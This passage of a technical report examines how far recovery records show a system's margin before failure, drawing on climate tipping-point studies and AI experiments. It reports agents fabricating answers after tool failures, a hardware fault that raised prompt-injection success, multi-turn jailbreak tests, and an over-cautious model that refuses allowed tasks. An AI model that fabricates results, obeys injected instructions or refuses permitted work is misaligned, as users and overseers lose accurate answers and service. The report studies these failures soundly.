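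Critics replied that the uncertainties were too large to predict a date from such records. Smolders, van Westen and Dijkstra (2024), in *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse*, attribute the "substantial criticism" to the many assumptions behind both the temperature substitute and the statistical method. (They quote the interval as 2025 to 2095.)

Smolders and colleagues tested extrapolation on a climate model simulation in which slowly adding fresh water to the North Atlantic had made the circulation collapse around model year 1758. They used data up to 1635, estimated recovery rates along a line across the South Atlantic, and extrapolated them to zero.

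| Measurement | Median forecast | Middle 80% of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Salinity | 1787 | 1688 to 2082 |
| Temperature | 1959 | 1750 to 2291 |

The salinity forecast put the collapse only 29 years too late, but the test was not blind, because Smolders and colleagues chose where to measure by finding where recovery slowed in two other simulations of the same ocean, one closer to collapse than the other. The method failed when they used data from before about model year 1300. The Atlantic temperatures that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen relied on showed no warning sign in this simulation.

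They also extended a straight line through λ rather than λ². If the tipping point is a fold, this puts the threshold too late, as it did in the worked example (5 instead of 2.8). Applied to reconstructions of real salinity from 1958 to 2023, the method gave an average collapse date of 2050, with 80% of estimates between 2037 and 2064. This is close to Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's date, but Smolders and colleagues warn that the agreement may be a coincidence.

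Other simulated collapses suggest that a useful warning needs a very long record. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, and the strength of the signal varied with latitude. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the standard warning signals depended on which years before the collapse they analysed. They instead proposed a physical signal based on how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concluded that the real circulation is heading towards tipping.

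Researchers also disagree about whether the circulation would tip at all. Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, found that it weakened under extreme conditions but did not collapse completely in any of 34 climate models. In the model Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, the circulation weakened almost in proportion to warming and recovered promptly when the climate cooled. It became weak enough to meet a common definition of collapse without passing a tipping point. By contrast, *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that models of every level of complexity can produce an abrupt, irreversible weakening given enough fresh water.

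Researchers disagree even about what has already happened to the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC). *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) argues that the warning signals are real, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) questions whether the circulation has weakened so far. Nobody can settle the disagreement by checking earlier forecasts of this kind against what happened, as traffic engineers could by comparing their forecasts with actual crashes.

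### Too early, too late or no warning

Extrapolation can misplace the threshold even when a system is approaching a fold. The straight-line rule for λ² is exact for the equation dx/dt = μ − x², but other systems follow it only close to their thresholds. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, shows how extrapolation can overestimate or underestimate the distance to the threshold.

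One of Lohmann's examples is the equation dx/dt = x − x³ + μ, where conditions worsen as μ rises and the threshold is at 0.385. Here λ² falls steeply at first and more gently near the threshold, so a line through early measurements reaches zero too soon. For measurements at μ = −0.4 and μ = −0.2, it reaches zero at 0.28. In a simple model of sea ice, λ² falls gently at first and steeply near the end, so the line reaches zero beyond the actual threshold, and an operator who used that forecast would overestimate the margin.

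The choice of measurement matters as well. Lohmann modelled the Atlantic with two northern regions where water sinks, and the sinking can stop in either one. In one scenario the whole circulation collapsed at once. The sum of temperature and salinity in one region gave a strong warning, although forecasts based on it came early. The strength of the flow into the other region gave no warning, even though that flow also collapsed. By analogy, a machine-learning model's accuracy might show no slowing while another measure of its behaviour did.

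Lohmann also describes a state with two tipping points, one reached when conditions worsen and the other when they improve. Recovery is slow near both. As conditions worsen, the system first moves away from the second tipping point, so recovery can speed up for a long time before it slows again. An operator who saw recoveries getting faster could wrongly conclude that the margin was growing.

In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025), Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues measured how far ahead extrapolation can predict tipping. They simulated many systems, some of which tipped, and used the trend in λ² to predict which would tip within a set time. The predictions were good close to the threshold and over short periods, but quickly got worse at longer range, even in an idealised system that met the method's assumptions.

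They then broke the assumptions in several ways. In one simulation, conditions worsened almost to the threshold and then improved. The falling trend was real, but the predicted collapse never came. In another, a second component of the system always recovered slowly, which hid the trend in the first component.

Suppose the model in the worked example has another component that always recovers at a rate of 1.0 per hour. The slowest component sets the overall recovery time, so the measured rate stays near 1.0, hiding the failing component's slowdown until its rate drops below 1.0. The failing component's rate λ follows λ² = 4 − 1.44s, where s is severity, so this happens at severity 2.1, three-quarters of the way to the model's threshold of 2.8.

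Failures that spread from one system to another can leave even less time for a warning. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a slow system whose output drives a faster one. When the slow system tips, it can push the fast one over its own threshold before the slow one has finished changing. Any useful warning for the fast system then appears only during the slow system's collapse. A model that depends on an outside data source could have the same problem if that source failed.

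In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) found that earlier alarms gave less accurate estimates of the threshold. The method raises an alarm when variance is clearly accelerating instead of rising in a straight line, then estimates the threshold as the point where variance would become infinite. In 100 simulated runs of a system with a threshold at 3.08, the alarm always came in time. In a tenth of the runs, though, it came before 2.4, and the estimated threshold was far too low. Later alarms gave better estimates, but these still varied considerably from run to run.

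Du Plessis and colleagues recommend forecasting whether tipping will occur within a stated period, because nobody can check a forecast that has no deadline. They also point out that the best alarm threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed collapse would do.

### Failing without slowing down

Slowing recovery is a warning sign that conditions are gradually approaching a threshold. A system can also fail without its threshold moving, when a run of random disturbances pushes it out of its normal state. Researchers call this noise-induced tipping.

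In the fold equation, failure requires x to fall from √μ to below −√μ. If w is the strength of the random disturbances (their variance per unit of time), Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the average time before this happens as

(π/√μ) × exp(8μ^(3/2) / (3w)),

provided that the disturbances are weak. With μ = 1 and w = 0.36, the average is about 5,200 units of time. Doubling w reduces it to about 130. The recovery rate is 2 in both cases, so a record of recovery rates would not distinguish a system that is likely to last 40 times longer than the other.

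A system can also fail because conditions change too fast for it to keep up, which researchers call rate-induced tipping. Imagine that the model's best setting moves steadily at speed v and the model has to follow it:

dx/dt = 1 − (x − vt)².

If the change stops at any moment, the model has a stable state with a recovery rate of 2, however far the setting has moved. Tests at one fixed severity after another would therefore show no slowing at all. But if y is the model's position relative to the moving setting, so that y = x − vt, the equation becomes

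dy/dt = (1 − v) − y².

This is the fold equation again, with 1 − v in place of μ. The model's lag stays bounded if v is below 1 and keeps growing if v is above 1. The threshold is a speed of shift, and a record of slow shifts contains little evidence about it.

Some warning is still possible if the speed rises gradually. The recovery rate of the moving system is 2√(1 − v), which falls from 2 at v = 0 to 1 at v = 0.75. Ritchie and Sieber (2018), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, note that autocorrelation and variance rose in a standard simulated example before the system came closest to its critical speed. They also show that noise can make a system fail below the critical speed. An abrupt change of speed could leave no time to detect a trend.

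A severity scale that measures only the size of a shift does not capture how fast it arrives.

### Small disturbances and large ones

Recovery rates measure how quickly a system returns from small disturbances, but the operator wants to know whether it can survive a large one. In the fold equation, the largest downward push the system can survive is the distance from √μ to −√μ, which is 2√μ and equals the recovery rate λ. This equality is specific to the fold equation, and other systems can recover quickly from small disturbances yet fail after a moderate one.

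Take a system whose displacement from normal, x, follows

dx/dt = −λx(1 − x/d).

When x is small, it shrinks at the rate λ, but when x is greater than d, the right-hand side becomes positive and x grows without limit. Because λ and d are independent, we can't work out where recovery stops from how x returns after small disturbances.

| Recovery rate λ | Largest disturbance survived, d | Share of disturbances survived, if sizes are spread evenly from 0 to 4 |
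|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 100% |

The system with λ = 1 recovers from small disturbances half as fast as the one with λ = 2 and d = 1, but it survives disturbances ten times as large. An operator who ranked these systems by recovery rate could choose the more fragile one.

The last column is an example of basin stability, a measure that Menck and colleagues proposed in 2013. The basin of a state is the set of starting points from which the system returns to it. Basin stability is the probability that a random disturbance leaves the system inside this basin. To estimate it, researchers draw many disturbances at random, simulate each one's outcome and calculate the share that end in recovery. With 500 simulations and a true value of 25%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points.

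In this report's terms, basin stability is the recovery curve R(s) averaged over a stated range of disturbances, and its value depends heavily on that range. If the disturbances in the table ran from 0 to 20, the system with d = 10 would survive only half of them. To learn where R(s) falls, the researcher has to include disturbances large enough to cause failure. This is easy in a simulation, but the operator's log contains no such disturbances.

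A basin can shrink while the state inside it remains stable. In *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026), this happens in a simple model of the Atlantic circulation as fresh water increases. The basin has no outer limit at first, but then one appears and moves closer to the normal state. If conditions change quickly, the system can end up outside the basin and collapse before the normal state loses its stability.

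### Choosing systems that have already collapsed

Researchers often test warning signals on systems they already know collapsed. For example, *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) reports an "excellent prediction" of the change from a tropical to an icehouse climate about 34 million years ago, based on sediment from before the change. Such a test can show that a signal preceded a collapse, but not how often the same signal appears without one.

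Suppose that 20 of 1,000 systems are about to collapse, and that a warning signal appears in 80% of those 20 and in 10% of the other 980. That produces 114 warnings, of which 98 are false, so only 14% of warnings precede a collapse. A researcher who studies only the collapsed systems will find the signal in 16 of the 20 and may consider it reliable, because the false warnings all occurred in systems outside the study.

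Choosing records because they end in collapse can also make a chance collapse look like an approaching threshold. Ritchie and Sieber report that Boettiger and Hastings found more false positives in simulated systems that had tipped by chance. A system that fails by chance must first drift far from its normal state, often through a region where the pull back towards normal is weak. Its record is therefore more likely to show rising variance and autocorrelation just before the collapse, even though conditions never worsened.

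This is the opposite of the problem with the log with missing failures. To learn how often slowing recovery gives a false alarm, the operator would also need records from comparable models that did not fail.

### Would an AI model slow down before failing?

None of this evidence comes from AI models, which tipping-point research uses mainly for forecasting. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on about 3.7 million simulated forecasting tasks to estimate how close a system is to its threshold. On average across 14 systems from climate science, engineering and biology, the model detected approaching transitions earlier and more accurately than the standard signals. This shows that an AI model can recognise slowing recovery and related patterns in other systems, but it doesn't show that AI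 models themselves recover more slowly before they fail. Du Plessis and colleagues also warn that deep learning forecasters remain prone to false alarms on cases unlike their training data.

A model's recovery time may not show how close it is to failure. In the fold equation, the same forces that hold the system in its normal state also bring it back after a disturbance, so recovery slows as those forces weaken. But if an AI system recovers because software restarts it after ten minutes, or because staff retrain it every Friday, its recovery time mostly reflects the schedule. That time could stay constant until a shift that neither a restart nor retraining can fix.

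Slowing is more plausible when a model adapts continuously, for example by learning from recent data. The operator could check this by testing several copies to failure, adding a small disturbance at each severity and timing the recovery. If λ fell along a similar curve for each copy, the operator could use that curve to interpret the deployed model's recovery rates. The curve would apply to the kind of shift and the speed of change used in the test.

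## What do recovery experiments on AI models show?

Researchers have tested recovery in AI models by disturbing them on purpose and recording every outcome, including the failures. We can therefore hide the failures and work out what an operator who saw only the recoveries would have concluded.

### Steering a model off topic

A language model represents concepts as patterns in its internal activity. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used these patterns to push models off topic. They asked a model to explain something, such as how to organise a closet, and added the pattern for an unrelated concept, such as culinary terms, to the model's activity at every step of its answer. This technique is called activation steering.

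Sometimes the model broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and started again, even though the push continued. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. Another language model graded the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the next one 75. The new attempt still mentioned Snell's law, a law of optics.

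McKenzie and colleagues counted a recovery whenever the model openly restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. This standard is looser than requiring a return to acceptable behaviour, since an answer whose score rose from 5 to 20 would count. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers.

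The 3.8% is about 185 recoveries. An operator who saw only those and took them for a complete record would calculate from the success-run bound that the model recovers at least 98.4% of the time. Some of the other 4,700 or so answers stayed on topic, and others may have drifted back without an open restart, so not all of them were failures. But first attempts scored 26 on average, compared with about 90 without steering, so many of the missing answers must have been poor.

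### Why recoveries cluster in the middle

Here, steering strength is the measure of severity. For each concept, McKenzie and colleagues calibrated a threshold, the strength at which first attempts scored 30 on average. In a separate experiment, they tried ten strengths, from three standard deviations below the usual threshold to three above it. Successful restarts were most common at 0.3 standard deviations below the threshold, where they made up 1.0% of answers.

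This peak is lower than 3.8% because the sweep used the same strength for every concept, which was too weak for some and too strong for others. The peak's exact position is uncertain because, with about 226 answers at each strength, 1.0% is only two or three answers.

It is clearer why corrections peak at moderate push strengths than exactly where the peak falls. A weak push rarely takes the model off topic, so there is usually nothing to correct. A strong push makes the text repetitive and incoherent, and the model seldom corrects itself. The invented figures below show how this affects a log that records only visible corrections.

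| Push | Chance the answer goes off topic | Chance of correcting it | Chance of a logged recovery | Chance of ending on topic, R(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 80% | 4% | 99% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Strong | 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If the model met 100 pushes of each strength, the log would contain 4 recoveries from weak pushes, 20 from medium ones and 2 from strong ones. The counts for weak and strong pushes are almost the same, although the model nearly always withstands weak pushes and nearly always fails under strong ones. An operator could easily misread the log as showing that strong pushes are rare, or that the model copes best with medium ones.

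The operator's log could have the same gap. If the software recorded only visible drops in performance that were followed by a recovery, the log would omit shifts that had no effect as well as failures, and the model would look less robust to mild shifts than it is.

Recovery also depends on whether the disturbance has ended. McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered answers that had gone off topic and had the same model continue them without steering, as if it had written them. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Under continued steering, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about 50% of those restarts improved the answer. An operator who tests recovery from a brief shift can therefore expect worse results if the shift persists.

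A model can recover more often by attempting more corrections, even if it gets no better at making them. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic, it restarted in 31.7% of answers instead of 7.4%. Successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8% of answers, but about half of all restarts still failed to improve the answer. Counting every restart as a recovery would therefore roughly double the reported recovery rate.

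### Hardware faults in AI agents

An AI agent works in several steps, so one mistake doesn't necessarily ruin the task. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* by simulating memory errors. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight (a number the model learned in training) and left the error in place until the run ended.

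On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks with software tools, the model Qwen3.6-27B made two kinds of visible error about equally often. In 11.0% of faulty runs, it sent a tool a malformed request. It still completed the task in 24.4% of these runs, either by detecting that the intended change had not happened or by comparing its request with the tool's required format. In another 11.3% of faulty runs, it repeated a single word fragment until it reached the length limit, and it completed the task in none of them.

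If we keep only the recoveries from these visible errors, every one involves a malformed request. An operator with only that record would have no reason to suspect that runaway repetition happens, even though it is just as common.

The zero recovery rate for runaway repetition is weak evidence that the model can't recover, because AgentDojo's software ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. With another turn, the model might have recovered in some runs. Recovery rates for malformed requests ranged from 25.9% for Qwen3.8-27B to 3.3% for Granite4.1-30B.

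Other faults produced fluent answers and valid actions that were wrong. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had made the agent obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading, and repeated the whole benchmark with that fault in place. Such attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, and in tasks based on the messaging service Slack the rate rose from 57% to 92%. The share of tasks the agent completed went from 56% to 58%, so someone checking only a log of completed tasks would have seen no damage. They chose this fault because it had already caused a failure. Across all the random faults, the success rate of attacks on this model hardly changed.

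### Fabricated recoveries

A false entry in a record of past recoveries can do as much harm as a missing one. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made one tool fail during each run. The failures included timeouts, refused permissions and results with some data missing. Because they knew the right answer to every task, they could separate real recoveries from confident wrong answers.

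Across 2,100 runs, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%, said they could not get the answer or gave none in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

Someone who carelessly logged every run that ends in a definite answer as a recovery would get a recovery rate of 62.9%, but more than a quarter of those recoveries would be fabricated answers. The last column of this table adds the correct and fabricated answers to show how each fault would appear in such a log.

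| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Apparent recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 74.7% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 72.0% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 61.4% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 46.5% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 21.9% |

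Missing data has the highest apparent recovery rate of the nine faults in the study, but only two faults have a lower true rate. An operator using this log would conclude that the agents handle missing data best.

The log would also rank the agents in the wrong order. Claude Haiku 4.5 would appear to recover in 81.9% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 73.1%, but their true rates were 62.9% and 67.6%. A harmful change could also look like an improvement. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, the share of correct answers stayed the same and fabrications rose to 25.6%, yet the apparent recovery rate would have risen from 62.9% to 71.1%.

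Some correct answers were not recoveries, because the fault had no effect. Kaynar and colleagues planned 324 runs with missing data, but in 17 the agent never made the request that would have triggered the fault, and in 84 the result contained nothing the software could remove. The agents answered correctly in about 128 of the 324 runs. If those include all 101 unaffected runs, the agents recovered from only about 27 of the 223 real faults, or 12%.

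Fabrication mostly happened when an agent accepted damaged data the first time it saw it. Half a table, for example, looks like a whole one. Errors such as a refused permission are hard to mistake for data, and agents that retried a visibly failing request three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs and usually ended by admitting failure.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that compared each answer with the results the tools had returned. It reduced fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when data were missing. If a tool returns only half the rows, a total calculated from them still matches what the agent received, so catching the error requires a source the fault has not affected.

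In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) ran an experiment on interrupted actions. An agent may update a support ticket and crash before it receives confirmation. If it then repeats the update, it may apply the change twice, and if it assumes the update succeeded, the change may never be made. Xu recorded what had really happened to the ticket separately from the agent system's own log.

In 100 crashes that came just after an action took effect, one version of the system did not check the ticket afterward and could not determine in any case whether the action had succeeded. Xu counted these outcomes as unresolved, not as recoveries, even though that version never repeated the action. If all three of the operator's outcomes at severity 5 were unresolved for the same reason, the log would contain no evidence about R(5).

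### Counting the missing facts an agent withstands

Few AI experiments explicitly report a margin. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so for agents that must decide whether an action is allowed. In one task, a user asks the agent to pay a supplier $42,800, but the person who approved the payment may authorise at most $30,000. If the agent's tools leave out that limit, the payment looks acceptable even though everything the agent reads is true.

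Each of the 300 tasks has between two and seven critical facts. The testers hide these facts in every possible combination, starting with one at a time, until the agent carries out the forbidden action. Severity is the number of hidden facts. If c is the number of critical facts in a task and m is the smallest number whose absence led to a failure, then

margin = the average of m/(c + 1) over all tasks.

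An agent that fails even with every fact available gets m = 0, and one that never fails gets m = c + 1, where c is the number of critical facts. In a task with three critical facts, an agent that first fails when two are missing scores 2/4, and one that never fails scores 4/4.

A task without a failure is right-censored at c, but the scoring rule gives it an exact number. If the scale continued beyond c, that number would be a lower bound, and the true tolerance could be far higher. Here the scale stops at c because no critical facts remain to hide, so a full score means that the agent never failed anywhere on the scale. The same rule would give the operator's model a tolerance of 6 just because the log stops at 5.

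The censored tasks can dominate the average when they are included as ordinary numbers. This table separates them for four of the ten models. The last column gives the average score, calculated from the published totals, for tasks in which the agent failed only after losing some facts.

| Model | Failed with all facts | Failed with some missing | Never failed | Margin | Average where some were missing |
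|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 9 | 56 | 235 | 84.8% | 35% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 16 | 85 | 199 | 75.4% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12 | 127 | 161 | 68.4% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 232 | 62 | 6 | 7.8% | 28% |

About 92% of GPT-6-Luna's margin comes from tasks with no observed failure. On tasks where missing facts caused a failure, it had the same average score as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The two models differ mainly in how often they fail. A reader who saw only 84.8% and 68.4% might instead think that GPT-6-Luna can lose more facts before it fails.

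Unlike the operator's log, testing every combination leaves no untested case between the mildest and the most severe, and it does not require assuming that a larger gap is always more dangerous. That assumption could easily be false here. In one task, a trip has a budget of $4,800, a base price of $4,380 and taxes of $520. If only the taxes are missing, the trip seems affordable. If the price is missing too, the agent may realise that it does not know the cost, and stop.

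Testing every combination does not remove chance, because each combination is scored on a single run. Suppose an agent had a 10% chance of taking the forbidden action on every run, whichever facts were hidden. A task with two critical facts has four combinations, including the one with nothing hidden, so the agent would receive a full score 66% of the time. With seven facts there are 128 combinations, and it would receive a full score about once in 700,000 attempts. As with the limiting stimulus in explosives testing, the result depends on how many trials the procedure includes. The tests also do not cover other kinds of shift, such as tools that return false facts.

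Another problem with the margin is that an agent that refuses every request scores 100%, because it never does anything forbidden, even though it is useless. So Zhang and colleagues paired each task with a version in which the same action is allowed. In that version of the payment task, the limit is $50,000.

GPT-6-Luna had the highest margin of the ten models, but it completed only 51.0% of the allowed tasks when it had all the facts and 23.1% when critical facts were missing. Caution is often right when a fact is missing, so Zhang and colleagues also ran tests in which the agent could ask for the hidden facts. They counted a success only if the agent asked, then refused the forbidden action and completed the allowed one. GPT-6-Luna succeeded in 30.5% of cases and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 58.4%, the reverse of their order by margin. GPT-6-Luna and Claude-Haiku-5.5 are small, fast versions,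 and larger models from the same developers may behave differently.

A record of completed tasks alone would mislead in the opposite direction. Given full information, Qwen3-14B completed 92.0% of the allowed tasks, more than any other model, but it also carried out 77.3% of the forbidden ones.

### Long conversations as survival data

Some researchers use methods from medical survival analysis to measure how long a model withstands pressure in a conversation. They count the turns until the first failure and treat a conversation that ends without a failure as censored.

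The usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each turn where a failure occurs, the analyst divides the number of conversations that survive the turn by the number still in progress when it begins. Multiplying these fractions up to a given turn gives the estimated chance that a conversation survives through that turn. For example, in a set of 100 conversations of different lengths, ten fail at turn 2, and 30 others end safely after turn 3. Twenty of the remaining 60 fail at turn 5, and another 20 end safely after turn 6. Five of the last 20 fail at turn 8.

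| Turn | In progress | Failures | Share surviving this turn | Chance of surviving so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 60 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 20 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The estimated chance of getting through eight turns is 45%. Of the 100 conversations, 65 never failed, but counting them all as survivors would give 65%, which is too high because 50 of them ended before turn 8. Leaving out those 50 would give 15 out of 50, or 30%, which is too low because it ignores the turns they did survive.

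The difference can be large. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, tested models that accept images and text in conversations of up to ten turns, in which users tried to draw out unsafe answers. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got through 32% of the conversations without an unsafe answer, but its Kaplan–Meier estimate for surviving eight turns was only 13%. Part of the gap could come from different definitions of an unsafe answer. After further training on conversations of this kind, the two figures were 72% and 71%.

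The calculation assumes conversations that end early would have gone on to fail at the same rate as the others. This is doubtful if longer conversations contain harder attacks, and Hu and colleagues note that attacks in their tests grew stronger as conversations went on. If the record contains no failures, the estimate is 100%, as with the likelihood of the operator's log.

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) used survival models to study why conversations fail. The researchers asked nine language models factual questions, kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct, and then challenged the model up to eight times, for example by appealing to an expert or insisting on a wrong answer. They defined failure as the first turn at which the model gave a wrong answer.

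Li and colleagues measured how much the meaning of the user's messages changed from turn to turn. A sudden change greatly increased the risk of failure, but a large total change over the conversation so far was associated with a lower risk. They concluded that this cumulative drift is "protective" because models adapt to it.

Survivorship could produce the same pattern. Suppose 50 conversations are fragile and fail 50% of the time at each turn, while 50 are robust and fail 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is 27.5% at turn 1. By turn 5, about 41 robust conversations remain but only three fragile ones, so the failure rate falls to about 8% even though no conversation has become safer. Total drift grows with every turn, so the conversations with the most drift are largely those that were robust enough to last.

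Li and colleagues reply that the effect is not a statistical artefact, because it appears in two different kinds of survival model. However, both models use the same conversations, so the same selection affects both. Another of their results suggests the opposite effect, since the quarter of conversations with the most total drift had a median survival of only 4.2 turns. Researchers could test whether drift protects a model by randomly assigning high or low drift to conversations and comparing the failure rates.

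### Models that adapt during use

Some models change as they recover. In continual test-time adaptation, an image classifier keeps adjusting itself to the images it receives. It has no correct labels to learn from, so it uses its own predictions. This can restore accuracy after a shift, but it also trains the model on its mistakes. Over time, these errors can build up until the model uses only a few labels for all images, which researchers call model collapse.

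*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compares many adaptation methods on long streams of degraded images, in which one kind of damage gradually gives way to another. The streams have three levels of difficulty. The table shows one classifier's accuracy without adaptation and with each of four established methods.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
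|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| EATA | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| CMF | 49.3% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |

EATA added 16 percentage points of accuracy on the easy stream and 22 on the medium one, but it did worse than no adaptation on the hard stream. CMF followed the same pattern. ROID held up much better on the hard stream, but the easy and medium results don't distinguish it from the other two methods. An operator who had seen only those results would have had good reason to trust EATA, because its benefit seemed to grow with severity.

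The unadapted classifier was nearly useless on the hard stream, so adaptation could not lower its accuracy much. The harm is easier to see with a stronger classifier, which had 14.8% accuracy on the hard stream without adaptation. CMF raised this classifier's accuracy by 7 points on the easy stream and 10 points on the medium stream, but cut it to 1.8% on the hard stream.

Collapse can also develop when severity does not increase. Lim and colleagues showed a classifier the same four styles of image 20 times over. With ETA, accuracy averaged 41.2% on the first pass and 34.2% on the last, close to the 32.5% it had without adapting. In a similar test with four kinds of image damage, ETA's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 35.8%, so repeated recovery can either strengthen or weaken a model.

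This undermines the assumption that all 300 of the operator's recoveries describe the same model. If the model retrained itself after each shift, the three recoveries at severity 5 show what it could tolerate at the time. If they came early in the log, its tolerance may since have fallen below 5, even if it has recovered from every milder shift.

One remedy is to reset the model to its original state periodically. On the hard stream, complete resets at fixed intervals raised ETA's accuracy from 0.3% to 9.8%, but each one also erased useful learning. Lim and colleagues instead reset only part of the model, and only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few labels, which they found to be a good sign of falling accuracy. This raised accuracy to 17.1%. This concentration can be measured without correct labels and, unlike slowing recovery, tracks the build-up of errors directly.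 Complete resets have a different advantage for an operator who wants to estimate tolerance, because the model is in the same state at the start of each shift that follows a reset.

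## Do recoveries from one kind of shift count for another?

The operator has graded every shift with a single number, but two shifts of severity 5 can differ in kind, and a model that recovers from one may not recover from the other. The three recoveries at severity 5 are good evidence about a fourth shift only if that shift resembles the first three.

Suppose a model relies on two measurements, temperature and pressure. A shift raises temperature by a standard deviations and pressure by b, and its severity is the distance moved, √(a² + b²). The model is far more sensitive to pressure and recovers only if

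0.1a + b < 0.8.

| Rise in temperature (a) | Rise in pressure (b) | Severity | 0.1a + b | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | Recovers |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 0.70 | Recovers |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Fails |
| 4.98 | 0.44 | 5 | 0.94 | Fails |

Tolerance is 8 when only temperature changes and 0.8 when only pressure does. A log of temperature shifts up to severity 5 would therefore contain only recoveries, even though the model fails under a pressure shift of severity 1. Tolerance can also differ between shifts in similar directions. The shifts in the first and last rows are only five degrees apart.

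Mixing kinds of shift can make the recovery curve rise with severity. If a tenth of the shifts at severity 1 affect pressure and every shift at severity 5 affects temperature, R(1) is 0.9 and R(5) is 1. The success-run bound at severity 4 counted the three recoveries at severity 5, a step that is valid only if R falls as severity rises.

The operator could calculate a separate bound for each kind of shift, but each bound would then be based on fewer recoveries. If the 300 recoveries divide equally among ten kinds, the lower bound on the average recovery rate is 0.905 for each kind, compared with 0.990 for the whole log.

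### Changed inputs and changed relations

Cai and colleagues also show how to divide a drop in performance between changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and answers. In their employment example, accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland.

Their method starts with a second model, a classifier that predicts which state a person comes from. When it can't predict someone's state with confidence, similar people live in both states, so the analyst can use this group for a fair comparison. Suppose the employment model is right for 68% of the group in West Virginia and 63% in Maryland (both figures are invented). The nine-point drop then has three parts.

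| Comparison | Accuracy | Cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in West Virginia, then shared kinds there | 70% to 68% | Familiar but difficult people are more common |
| Shared kinds in West Virginia, then in Maryland | 68% to 63% | Similar people have different chances of employment |
| Shared kinds in Maryland, then everyone there | 63% to 61% | Some people are of kinds rare or absent in West Virginia |

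Each cause has its own remedy. If difficult cases have become more common, developers can retrain the model on the old data and give those cases more weight. If similar people now have different chances of employment than before, the old answers are misleading, and developers need new answers or additional input variables. If the people are unlike those in the old data, developers need examples of them.

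Repeated recoveries through retraining on reweighted old data show that a model can handle changes in how common each kind of input is. They are little evidence that it would recover from a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, because reweighting cannot correct old answers that are no longer true.

### Distance and harm

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appeared earlier in the definition of stability, is a common measure of the size of a shift. If P is the original distribution and Q the new one,

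D(Q‖P) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x before and after the shift. If a coin goes from 50% heads to 90%, the divergence is 0.37. In the opposite direction it is 0.51, so this is not a distance in the everyday sense.

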